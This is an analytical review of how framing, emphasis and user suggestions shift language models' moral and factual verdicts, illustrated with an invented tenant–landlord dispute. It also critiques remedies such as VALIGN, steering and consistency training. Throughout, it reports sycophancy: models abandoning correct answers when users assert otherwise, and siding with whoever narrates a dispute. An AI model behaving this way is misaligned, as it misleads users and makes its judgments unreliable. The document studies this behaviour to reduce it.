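Seeing both answers side by side mostly made the models more likely to keep their first answer, and improved their accuracy very little. They gave up correct answers less often (about 31 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent in conversation), but they also corrected wrong ones less often (56 per cent, against 66 per cent). If half the original answers were right, as was roughly the case, the models would end up with about 62 per cent correct side by side and 61 per cent in conversation.

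Models gave way most often, 84.5 per cent of the time, when the user stated what the answer should be without giving reasons. The weaker case seems to have prevailed because it came last and from the user, although a model might also take such a sentence as an instruction. Kim and Khashabi didn't test moral questions, which have no answer key, and the effect there could be stronger or weaker.

### Reconciling two verdicts

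One could also ask a model to reconcile its own verdicts. Suppose it sided with the tenant after reading his account and with the owner after reading hers, and the mediator then shows it both answers and asks which is right. This differs from giving it both accounts at the start, because the model may react to its earlier verdicts and the contradiction between them as well as to the dispute.

Suttle and Lillis's one-sided trials suggest how large that reaction can be. Each trial gave a judge an argument against its original verdict, sometimes with that verdict in the conversation and sometimes without it. Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning off, changed sides in 29 per cent of cases without the verdict and 88 per cent with it. For GPT-5.1 on low reasoning, including the verdict lowered the rate from 19 per cent to 6. Since Haiku tends to abandon its earlier answers and GPT-5.1 tends to keep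 them, a reconciled verdict may reflect that tendency more than how either model would weigh the two accounts afresh.

### A test that would settle it

A direct test would use disputes like the one over the flat and include every fact in every version. Frame A would stress the tenant's side and frame B the owner's. The model would judge a plain account, A alone, B alone, A then B, B then A, and A twice with B once. It would judge the whole set once with a strong version of A and once with a weak one.

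A separate group of people would rate the strength of each retelling, as in Chong and Druckman's experiments, but their ratings may not match how strongly the retellings affect every model. In Triedman and Shmatikov's study, the effects of individual arguments on two models from different families had a median correlation of only 0.51. The conditions with A alone and B alone would show how strong each frame is for the model being tested.

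Suppose the score is the percentage of answers that side with the tenant. In this invented example, the plain account scores 50, strong A scores 70, weak A scores 58, and B, which is always strong, scores 30. The table shows how four kinds of judge would respond when given both frames. The last column averages the three possible orders.

| Kind of judge | Strong A, then B | B, then strong A | Weak A, then B | B, then weak A | Weak A twice, B once |
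|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames cancel out | 50 | 50 | 38 | 38 | 46 |
| Stronger frame dominates | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Last frame dominates | 30 | 70 | 30 | 58 | 49 |
| Weak frame backfires | 50 | 50 | 24 | 24 | 20 |

In the first row, the effects add up. Weak A adds 8 and B subtracts 20, so together they give 50 + 8 − 20 = 38, and a second copy of A adds another 8. In the second row, weak A makes no difference once B is present, no matter how many copies there are. In the last row, the tenant would have done better to say nothing, because the score is 24, lower than the 30 for B alone.

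Two strong frames are not enough to tell these judges apart, because three of the four rows begin with 50 and 50. The first two scores in the other row also average 50, so researchers who shuffled the order and published only the mean would conclude that the frames had cancelled out, even though every verdict had followed the last frame. The final column can also mislead, because a judge that follows the last frame scores 49 there only because A comes last in two of the three orders, which could be mistaken for an effect of repetition.

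A judge that answers at random when the accounts conflict would also average 50 with two strong frames, so researchers would need to run each prompt several times and look at how the answers vary within a dispute. They would also need about 560 independent answers per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of telling 38 from 30 at the 5 per cent significance level. Those answers would have to come from many disputes, because repeated runs of the same dispute are not independent.

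Repeating A also makes the tenant's side longer. Model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so one version of the prompt should replace the second copy of A with neutral text of equal length. Another should replace it with a separate account from someone who agrees with the tenant, such as a neighbour, because an independent account adds a little evidence and a repeated one doesn't. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) makes the same comparison for factual questions, setting a government record against two social media sources in one prompt and against a single source shown twice in another.

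## Why do models follow emphasis, and what reduces it?

The tenant's and the owner's accounts of the flat contain the same facts, so any difference between the verdicts has to come from how the model processes the text. Researchers have proposed several causes, and some have tried to remove the effect by changing the prompt, the model's internal calculations or its training. Each remedy could also make a model less responsive to evidence.

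### Possible causes

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. When a story opens with a man losing his job, the rest of it is probably sympathetic to him more often than when it opens with a landlord's bills, so a model could learn to side with whoever the story follows. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a casual first-person post and a formal third-person report can contain the same moral facts but resemble very different parts of the training text.

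The best evidence from inside models concerns a simpler cue than emphasis, a remark such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) draws on earlier work that traced the effect of such remarks to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads form during pretraining, and later training changes when the model uses them and how strongly they affect its answers. If emphasis works the same way, both stages of training contribute to its effect.

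The later stages of training reward answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement, which could explain why models side with the narrator. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions or let models answer freely, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 changed the other way. But a tendency to agree can't explain why narrators' attempts to defend themselves often backfired.

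A model may also treat emphasis as a clue to who is speaking, and either give that person the answer they seem to want or trust them less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favour an explanation of this kind because, in 37.9 per cent of their disputes, the verdict stayed the same after trivial edits but flipped when the voice changed. But changing the voice also introduced new labels and a new closing question, so the figure is weak evidence. A better test would keep the tenant's account word for word and attribute it once to him and once to a neutral caseworker. If the verdict changed, the model would be responding to the supposed author.

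The remaining possible explanation is that the cases are close, but this explains only why a small influence can change a verdict, and the influence itself needs another cause. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the correlation between how unsettled a model was about a dispute and how often its verdict flipped ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. (The abstract gives higher figures, from an analysis that kept the two measurements separate.) Squaring 0.23 and 0.49 shows that closeness accounts for between 5 and 24 per cent of the variation in flips. Measurement error probably lowers these figures, but other causes could still account for much of the variation.

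### Reading a model's layers

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every word or word fragment. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns the final hidden state h into a score for every word the model could write next. Hwang and colleagues applied the same matrix to the earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens:

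scores at a layer = W × h

This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. To see how a frame affects the choice, they compared the scores of the two options:

margin = score of the original choice − score of the other option

shift = margin with the frame − margin without it

If the original choice leads by 1.5 in the plain version and trails by 0.5 in the framed one, the shift is −2.0. Hwang and colleagues then compared the average shift in cases where the verdict flipped with the average in cases where it didn't. The two averages were almost the same in the early and middle layers and separated sharply in the last few. The exception was value-laden narration, which produced modest differences from the middle layers onwards. They conclude that framing mostly affects the final stage, where the model selects an answer, rather than its earlier representation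 of the case.

That conclusion is too strong. The final scores determine which cases count as flipped, so some separation in the last layers is almost guaranteed. The lack of separation in earlier layers is also weak evidence, because a model could represent a situation as urgent long before it favours A or B. Hwang and colleagues' own remedy also relies on finding framing effects about two-thirds of the way through the model.

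They then looked at which words the logit lens brought up under each frame.

| Frame | Words that stood out | Hwang and colleagues' interpretation | A simpler possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | Word fragments, some from other languages | A reorganisation spread across the model's representation of values | The method found no readable signal |
| Time horizon | "immediate", "instantly", "OUT" | A sense of urgency | The frame itself uses words such as "immediately" |
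| Vivid detail | "tie", "tied", "escape", "silent" | Greater ambivalence | "Tie" was one of the answers the prompt allowed |

The last row is good evidence of ambivalence, at least in Llama, where "tie" and "tied" appeared. A model that leans towards "tie" is closer to declining to choose, which would fit the finding that vivid detail flipped no more verdicts than paraphrasing did. The first row doesn't show how the strongest frame works.

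### VALIGN

Hwang and colleagues' remedy, VALIGN, tries to anchor a model to its own values. The researchers first give the model a standing instruction to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and be guided by core values. They then ask it what values it uses to make decisions, and record its hidden state at the end of the question. They clean and rescale the recorded state to get the value direction, ŵ.

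Next, to find directions that are sensitive to framing, they subtract the hidden state for each plain case from the hidden state for a version with more vivid, less vivid, short-term or long-term wording. From these differences they extract the four directions along which the hidden state varies most, v̂₁ to v̂₄.

When the model judges a new case, it receives the instruction again, and VALIGN alters the hidden state at one layer in two steps:

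h* = h + αŵ

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · v̂_i) v̂_i

The first step adds α times the value direction ŵ to the hidden state h. The second removes the parts of the result that lie along the four framing directions. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but a simplified example can use two. If h = (3, 2), ŵ = (0.8, 0.6), α = 1 and the only framing direction is (0, 1), the first step gives (3.8, 2.6) and the second gives (3.8, 0). The second step erases everything the second number represented, which could include evidence as well as emphasis.

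The table shows flip rates averaged over the three frames. The last column shows roughly how often paraphrases flipped the untreated models' verdicts.

| Model | Untreated | Values instruction alone | Full VALIGN | Paraphrase, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% | 18% |

In Qwen, a general instruction about values produced nearly all of the improvement without any change to the hidden state. Mistral's flip rate under value-laden narration fell only from 36.3 to 31.5 per cent.

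Llama improved most with VALIGN, and its flip rate fell well below the rate for plain paraphrases without VALIGN. VALIGN must therefore have made Llama's answers steadier in general, and may have done little about framing in particular. In the main results, 14.0 points of the 15.4-point drop came from flips that involved only a small shift in the model's ten answers. Another table divides the untreated flips differently, which would make that figure about 6 points. Testing paraphrases under VALIGN as well would show how much of the gain is specific to framing.

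A lower flip rate doesn't prove that a method has found the cause. When Hwang and colleagues added random noise to Qwen's hidden state as a comparison, the model's flip rate under a changed time horizon fell from 37.9 to 26.7 per cent.

The parts of VALIGN also depend on one another. Without the instruction, Llama flipped about 31 per cent of its verdicts, slightly more than without VALIGN at all. Without the second step, it flipped 45.6 per cent when the time horizon changed, compared with 30.2 per cent without VALIGN. The value direction helped a lot with value-laden narration, but Llama did slightly better without it on the other two frames.

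VALIGN may have made Llama and Mistral steadier partly by making them less responsive to evidence. In the role conflicts, the right answer depends on how strong each obligation is, so a model has to use the facts. VALIGN lowered Llama's accuracy on these cases by 5 to 14 points compared with the untreated model under the same frames. It lowered Mistral's by 19 points under value-laden narration and hardly changed it under the other frames, while Qwen's rose by 1 to 17 points. All three models improved on the medical cases, but Llama scored exactly 50.0 per cent under both frames tested. It would get the same score by always choosing the same letter, if each letter was right equally often.

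### Does reasoning help?

Hwang and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. When they told models to evaluate the case objectively, the flip rates were 50.7 per cent for Llama, 52.3 for Mistral and 53.1 for Qwen. Asking for reasoning first produced higher rates, such as 58.3 per cent for Qwen. The researchers conclude that these prompts make models more sensitive to framing.

Flip rates this close to 50 per cent are suspicious because verdicts chosen by coin toss would also differ from the earlier ones half the time. One explanation is that the researchers compared framed verdicts under the new prompts with unframed verdicts under the old one. The paper doesn't state whether they collected the unframed verdicts again. The only hint is an appendix remark that these prompts raise measured sensitivity by shifting the base answers, meaning the unframed verdicts. If the researchers reused the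 old ones, the flip rate would include every verdict that the new prompt changed by itself. There could be many of these, as there were when van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed their instructions.

Vivid detail flipped 8.6 per cent of Mistral's verdicts with no treatment and 48.7 per cent under the instruction to be objective. That instruction is unlikely to have made a weak frame more than five times as powerful, so this result also suggests a problem with the comparison. Answers to the reasoning prompt were limited to 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which could have cut some off before the verdict. These results therefore can't show that reasoning makes models more susceptible to framing.

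Results from other studies differ on how much reasoning helps. Elkins and Chun found that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57 per cent less sensitive to negation than the ordinary version, with an index of 0.20 instead of 0.47, but they compared only one pair of models, and the confidence intervals overlap. In the everyday disputes, four reasoning models still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the instructions changed, compared with 22 to 28 per cent for ordinary models on a smaller set of unaltered posts. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on.

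The differences between the tasks may explain this. By working through a sentence, a model can notice that disagreeing with "he should not rob the store" means allowing the robbery, so reasoning can correct a misreading. When a dilemma mentions family or suffering, the model may already understand it correctly but still has to decide how much these things matter, and reasoning can justify either answer.

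Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for signs in the written reasoning that a model had checked its conclusion. In disputes where models checked under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent where they never checked. When one model checked its conclusion on a dispute, the others usually did too. This suggests that hard cases cause both the checking and the disagreement, and that checking itself probably doesn't make judgments unstable.

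### Turning sensitivity up or down

Sauter and Schirmer adjusted the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B to control how strongly it responded to added benefits, suffering or family ties. For each dilemma, they subtracted the hidden state for the original text from that for the longer version, which gives a difference u. They then averaged these differences into a steering direction:

s = Σ wu / Σ w

The weight w is the increase in the probability of breaking the moral rule, or zero if the probability fell. If the added text raised that probability from 0.30 to 0.50, w is 0.20. The new hidden state is h + αs, rescaled to the length of h. A positive α should strengthen the response to the added text, and a negative α should weaken it.

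Steering worked in both directions on 32 held-out dilemmas. The strongest negative setting pushed the average response to zero or beyond, but it also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 points. A written instruction to ignore the added factor was harder to calibrate, although for benefits it had a stronger effect than steering did.

But a response beyond zero means that, after steering, a good reason to break the rule made the model less likely to break it. The weights favour dilemmas in which the model moved towards breaking the rule, so subtracting the direction may push it towards keeping the rule, whatever the text contains. The researchers seem to have steered the model only on the longer versions and compared the results with its unsteered responses to the originals. Steering it on both versions would show whether the gap between them shrinks.

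This kind of steering is bound to make a model respond less to any evidence in the added text. Sauter and Schirmer think the people who deploy a model should make that choice, since a legal system might need to follow rules strictly while a personal assistant might need to consider relationships.

### Supplying the other frame

Druckman found that framing affected people less when they also read the opposite description of a problem. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) applies a similar idea to social stereotypes, but has the model produce the opposite description itself. The model answers a question, considers a version with the opposite framing, writes guidelines for a fair answer, then revises its first response.

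Their measure, framing disparity, is the difference between a model's bias on positively and negatively worded questions:

framing disparity = bias on positive questions − bias on negative questions

A small Llama model scored −13.3 on positive questions about disability and 28.1 on negative ones, a disparity of −41.4, although the two scores averaged only 7.4. Across eight models, DeFrame cut the size of the disparity between positive and negative questions by 92 per cent and overall bias by 93 per cent on the BBQ benchmark.

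These results come from questions where the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is always "Unknown". A model that always answered "Unknown" would therefore show no bias and no disparity. The benchmark also has versions with enough information to identify the right person. Only those versions can test whether a model still uses evidence after considering the other frame.

In the flat example, the method would have the model rewrite the tenant's account from the owner's side before judging. This could draw the model's attention to neglected facts without removing any information, but the rewriting might introduce errors, as it did in several of the studies of emphasis.

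### Consistency training

The remedies so far act while a model is answering, but consistency training changes the model itself by teaching it to respond the same way with and without a cue. *Position* (2026) writes this aim as f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model, x is a prompt and g is a change that should make no difference, such as adding the user's opinion. It treats sycophancy as a failure of this rule.

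Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the method. In the first, the model answers a question without a cue, and the researchers then train it to give that same answer when a user suggests a wrong one. The second trains the hidden states to match, by minimising

loss = average of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

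Here h₀ comes from the model before training, and the average covers all layers and the words that both prompts share at the end. Before training, the researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B by copying hidden states from its run on the prompt without the cue into its run on the prompt with the cue. The model then resisted wrong suggestions 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. Both forms of training made models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

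A later paper, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), introduced versions of consistency training that match other internal parts of a model and applied them to further problems, such as users who become increasingly frustrated. But Gupta and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

Irpan and colleagues used only wrong suggestions, so their test couldn't show whether a trained model would also ignore right ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this with four forms of consistency training on two small models. They added a right or wrong suggestion to questions that the models had answered wrongly without one. After training, right suggestions had lost about as much influence as wrong ones, with a difference of −2 to +7 percentage points depending on the method and model. This makes sense because ignoring every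 suggestion is the easiest way to meet the training goal.

The effect of the training also depended heavily on where the suggestion appeared. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect in both models. Gupta and colleagues corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining errors by resetting the attention heads that carry the suggestion, so the models were still using that mechanism. One trained model seemed more resistant than it was because it had started answering D on more than half of all questions.

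A suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason for B, even when B is right, so a model that is unaffected by it might still respond to a change in a loan applicant's credit score from 672 to 700. Emphasis is harder to separate from evidence because it can run through every sentence that states the facts. Training a model to give the same verdict on both accounts of the flat would also require pairs in which a changed fact should change the verdict.

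Even then, the model might not learn to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues adjusted the training answers according to whether the suggestion was right, and this mostly made the training less effective against wrong suggestions.

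## When is it reasonable for a judgment to follow the emphasis?

Whether to remove the influence of emphasis depends on whether following it is a mistake. The simplest argument that it is a mistake is that emphasis doesn't change the facts that a verdict should depend on. Whether the owner of the flat is doing wrong depends on what she and her tenant have done and what will happen to them. Moving the mother's care home to the opening line changes none of this, so nothing in the case justifies a different verdict.

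Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) illustrates this requirement with the trolley problem. Someone who thinks it is wrong to divert the trolley should still think so when the narrator has a Scottish accent, because an accent makes no moral difference. If wording and order make no moral difference either, they shouldn't change the judgment.

### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

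Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, uses framing effects to challenge moral intuitions, the moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from anything else. The argument has four premises:

1. If people form an intuition in circumstances that make it unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuition needs support from other beliefs.
2. Where framing affects people's intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
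3. Framing affects moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People ought to know this.

Many moral intuitions are therefore unjustified without further support. A reader who finds it obvious that the owner is doing wrong would need an argument for that judgment.

Demaree-Cotton objects that, under the second premise, a framing effect that changed one judgment in a thousand would make all of them unreliable. She replaces the premise with the claim that intuitions are unreliable if they are *sufficiently likely* to depend on the frame, then uses published experiments to estimate how likely that is.

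In one of these, by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a car lies about a defect. Participants judged the lie when told to a stranger and when told to a friend. Among those who read about the stranger first, 88 per cent thought it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66 per cent of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton treats the 22-point difference as the chance that the order determined a person's answer, so 78 per cent of answers would have been the same in either order.

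Across 30 statistically significant framing effects, the share of judgments that would have changed under the other framing ranged from 4 to 40 per cent and averaged 20. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unacceptable chance of error was 45 per cent.

The comparison favours intuitions even more than it seems to, because when two verdicts contradict each other, one of them is right. If 20 per cent of verdicts depend on the frame and both frames are equally common, framing makes only 10 per cent of verdicts wrong. Framing alone would produce an error rate of 45 per cent only if 90 per cent of verdicts depended on it.

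But the 80 per cent figure comes from comparing separate groups, so it is probably too high. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people under both frames and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Demaree-Cotton also acknowledges that several frames may act at once outside the laboratory. If three frames each left 80 per cent of verdicts unchanged, and their effects were independent, about 51 per cent of verdicts (0.8³) would remain unchanged under all three. She knew of no research on how frames combine.

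A reader's verdict can also stay the same while their confidence in it changes. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this effect on the strength of intuitions still needs explaining, even if the verdicts are fairly stable. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that framing would be a problem even if it changed only a minority of moral judgments, partly because people usually can't tell which of their own judgments are in that minority.

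### What a choice of words reveals

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a frame contains no evidence. Sher and McKenzie (2006) challenge this assumption in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. They argue that two descriptions should lead to the same decision only if they are *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Logically equivalent descriptions can fail this test because speakers don't choose their words at random.

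In one of their experiments, participants started with one cup full of water and one empty. The researchers asked them to pour water from one into the other and then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Both cups were then half full, so either would do. But participants set out the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked for a cup that was a quarter full or three-quarters empty, and for one that was three-quarters full or a quarter empty. Listeners evidently took "empty" to mean that the cup had become emptier.

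*Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes a second experiment, which tested speakers. Participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the result. When each colour came up three times, 83 per cent reported the number of blacks if the die had one black side, but only 36 per cent did so if it had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

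A listener who hasn't seen the die can use this. Suppose both dice are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the die has one black side, given a report of three blacks, is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70

If everyone else reported the number of whites, a report of three whites would lower the probability to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a listener who treated them alike would be ignoring evidence.

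This gives a rational explanation for some familiar framing effects. People rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the possibility that shoppers take "75% lean" to mean the beef is leaner than usual.

The evidence is weaker for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie showed people both programmes in full, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. Sher and McKenzie regard this result as preliminary. The thesis *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* describes a conflicting experiment by van Buiten and Keren, in which people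 acting as advisers preferred to talk about survival whichever programme they had to promote. If advisers for both programmes prefer the same wording, a listener could learn little from it about which programme an adviser is promoting.

### One act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends a response to framing that doesn't depend on learning anything about the speaker. A person can know that two descriptions refer to the same act, he argues, and still reasonably value it differently under each. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. When Agamemnon thinks of the sacrifice as obeying the goddess Artemis, he prefers it to failing his ships and people. When he thinks of it as murdering his daughter, he would rather fail them. In symbols, he prefers

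F₁(o) to A, and A to F₂(o)

where o is the sacrifice, A is failing his people, and F₁ and F₂ are the two descriptions.

Bermúdez argues that following the emphasis can be reasonable because people value things for reasons, and each description draws attention to different reasons. Someone facing a complicated choice ought to respond to all of them, which may mean considering the choice under several descriptions. In the disease problem, by contrast, people usually don't notice that the two versions are equivalent, and they tend to give up their differing answers when someone points it out.

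But Agamemnon still has to sail or stay. Having two opposite preferences may be a sensible stage in his thinking, but he can't act on both. If he killed Iphigenia only because a priest happened to speak to him last, having considered both sides earlier would not justify his decision.

In the dispute over the flat, giving notice helps an elderly woman stay in her care home but also forces a child to leave her home. A reader can reasonably be moved by both descriptions. Bermúdez's argument is a good reason to think about the notice in both ways, but not to side with whichever party's account the reader happens to get.

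### Who chose the emphasis?

Information leakage could justify siding with an account only if the account's emphasis is evidence about the dispute, which depends on how the writer chose what to emphasize. Suppose a reader starts with no view about which party has the better case, and every account contains the same facts. The first two columns of figures in this table are invented, and the last two follow from them by Bayes' rule.

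| Who chose the opening | Chance of opening with the lost job if the tenant has the better case | Chance of opening with the lost job if the owner has the better case | Probability that the tenant has the better case, after the lost-job opening | Same probability, after the care-home opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| The owner | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| A neutral official | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
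| An experimenter tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The tenant would probably open with his lost job whether his case was strong or weak, so a reader learns almost nothing about the strength of his case from that choice. The same is true of the owner and the care home. A reader who knew who had written each account could therefore justify a difference of only about 3 percentage points between their judgments of the two accounts.

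A party who emphasises the other side's troubles reveals more. If the tenant opened with the care home, he might know his own case was weak, or he might be unusually fair-minded. People seem to notice when a speaker passes up the flattering description. *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* describes a study in which Keren asked people about two butchers, one advertising meat as "75% lean" and the other as "25% fat". Participants preferred to buy from the first but trusted the second more. The mismatch was smaller when Keren asked about trust before asking where they would buy.

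An official's emphasis can work like a recommendation. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) reviews similar evidence about defaults, the options that apply when people make no choice. When participants learned that policymakers had made organ donation the default, they were more likely to infer that the policymakers favoured it. The inference was sensible, because participants who chose a default themselves tended to pick the one that matched their own views.

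Similarly, a caseworker who has interviewed both parties and opens with the lost job may think it matters most. Given the figures in the table, the choice of opening would justify a difference of about 30 points. But the reader should give the opening no more weight than she would give the caseworker's stated opinion, and none if the office's form always puts the tenant's circumstances first.

When an experimenter chooses the emphasis by tossing a coin, it provides no information about the dispute. But readers rarely know about the coin toss, so they may respond as they would to an ordinary writer. McKenzie and colleagues compare this with a visual illusion in which two identical table tops look different because the drawing contains depth cues. A man who lost his sight at three and regained it forty years later sees them as the same size, but only because he has trouble seeing depth in pictures.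 Similarly, a reader who is unaffected by randomly chosen emphasis may be bad at noticing what speakers imply.

This explanation is testable. McKenzie and colleagues report that the framing effect weakened when Leong and others prevented people from drawing inferences about the speaker. If a reader knows about the coin toss and still follows the emphasis, information about the writer can't justify doing so.

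### Informative and idle emphasis

Even a random emphasis can help a reader by reminding her of something she has neglected. Bermúdez cites an experiment in which people chose between a small payment now and a larger one later. They were more willing to wait when the offer stated that taking the money now meant getting nothing later. They could have worked this out themselves, but the fuller wording may have brought it to mind.

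A reminder can also lead a reader to give a fact too much weight. Suppose a reader would give the tenant's hardship a weight of 0.5 after careful thought, but gives it only 0.3 after quickly reading a plain account. The tenant's account might raise the weight to 0.5, which would be an improvement, or to 0.7, which would be as far from 0.5 as the original 0.3.

The two arguments therefore justify following emphasis when it is evidence of what the writer knows or thinks, or when it reminds the reader of a reason she had neglected. Once she has taken into account what the emphasis shows about the writer and considered every reason, it gives her no new information and should carry no further weight. If she has considered both accounts carefully and her verdict still changes each time she rereads one of them, she is probably following emphasis that is no longer informative.

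Nobody can directly observe whether a reader has considered a reason. An experimenter could ask her to state the best points on each side before judging, but she might list the care home and still give it too little weight.

### When there may be no right weights

This distinction assumes that careful thought would lead the reader to a definite set of weights. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, their commentary on Bermúdez, that it sometimes won't. They point out that the demand for invariance assumes a person's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, either one is better by the person's own values or the two are exactly equal.

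Completeness is a demanding requirement. Someone might value a mug at between $5 and $10 without having an exact price at which buying it and not buying it are equally good. Values can also conflict with no principle to settle the conflict, as in Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops an account of rational decision-making that does not require completeness.

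Suppose neither of two options is better than the other, and no third option is better than either. A person might pick one of them under one frame and the other under a different frame. If a choice is a mistake only when a better option was available, this person has made no mistake, even though their choice depends on the frame.

In the dispute over the flat, suppose the tenant's hardship has a value of +4 in favour of judging that the owner is doing wrong, and her own needs have a value of −5. If w is the weight on his hardship, the weighted sum is

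4w − 5(1 − w) = 9w − 5

If any weight from 0.45 to 0.60 is reasonable, the sum can be anywhere from −0.95 to +0.40, so either verdict is reasonable, and it is reasonable for a reader to follow the emphasis in choosing between them. If the reasonable weights instead run from 0.60 to 0.75, the sum is always positive, and a reader who sides with the owner because of the emphasis has made a mistake.

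This objection is probably right about some hard cases, but it is difficult to know which ones. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that the leading formal models of choice offer no guidance on how to combine conflicting values. Without such guidance, people could excuse almost any reversal by calling the case hard.

The objection is also more convincing for choices than for beliefs. A tribunal may have to either uphold the notice or cancel it, even if neither is better. But a reader who says that the owner is doing wrong is making a claim about the balance of reasons, and if that balance is indeterminate, her claim is unfounded. Whichever account she read, she should say that the case could reasonably go either way.

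Sher and McKenzie note that repeated choices raise a further problem. The person with the mug could buy it for $9 under one description and sell it for $6 under another. Both prices are within the reasonable range, but together the two choices leave him without the mug and $3 poorer. Similarly, a tribunal that let emphasis settle hard cases could rule differently for two tenants in the same position because one wrote a more skilful account. Each ruling might be permissible on its own, but the tribunal would have no good reason to give the tenant who lost.

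## What stability should alignment require?

Some reversals are mistakes and others are reasonable, so a developer who trains a model to change its judgments as rarely as possible may remove both kinds. A better standard has to distinguish judgments that should stay the same from those that may change.

Developers' documents and studies of framing suggest six possible requirements for stability. The dispute over the flat provides three pairs of prompts for testing them. In the equivalent pair, the prompts differ in whether the tenant "has missed three of his last twelve payments" or "has made nine" of them. The same-facts pair consists of the tenant's account and the owner's. In the last pair, one prompt adds an argument: "Nobody should put a child out of her home over three payments."

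In the table, p(x) is the share of runs in which a model sides with the tenant after reading prompt x. T is the tenant's account, O is the owner's, and N is a plain list of the facts.

| Standard | Requirement | A bad way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict always | p(x) = p(y) for any two versions of the dispute | Answer "deny" to every tenant's appeal |
| Same verdict on equivalent wordings, limited movement elsewhere | p(x) = p(y) for equivalent versions, and the average of p(T) − p(O) over many disputes stays within a limit | Apply a fixed prejudice against tenants |
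| Equal movement towards either side | p(T) − p(N) = p(N) − p(O) | Agree with whoever wrote the account |
| Verdict survives the other frame | The verdict on one account stays the same when the model also reads the other | Stick to one answer whatever the second account contains |
| Names what the prompt played down | The answer mentions every main fact on both sides | Mention the care home, then ignore it |
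| Shows instability as uncertainty | Stated confidence matches the share of versions that produce the same verdict | Hedge on every dispute |

### Trying the standards on the flat

Requiring a model to give the same verdict every time is right for "missed three" and "made nine". It is nearly right for the two accounts, but it would also fail a model that sensibly treats a caseworker's choice of opening as evidence. It is wrong for the added argument, because it would fail a model that changes its verdict for a good reason.

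The second standard is more flexible, but flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the flip rate needs a limit too. Added arguments need their own limit, because how far a verdict should move depends on how good the argument is. A five-point shift might be too large a response to "everyone I know agrees with me" and too small a response to a consideration the model had missed.

Equal movement is the weakest of the six standards. Suppose p(N) is 50 per cent, p(T) is 90 per cent and p(O) is 10 per cent. The model passes because it moves 40 points each way, yet writers on either side get the ruling they wanted 90 per cent of the time. A model could pass on the equivalent pair in the same way. The standard also requires the tenant's and owner's arguments to move the verdict equally, which they should not do if the tenant's is good and the owner's is bad.

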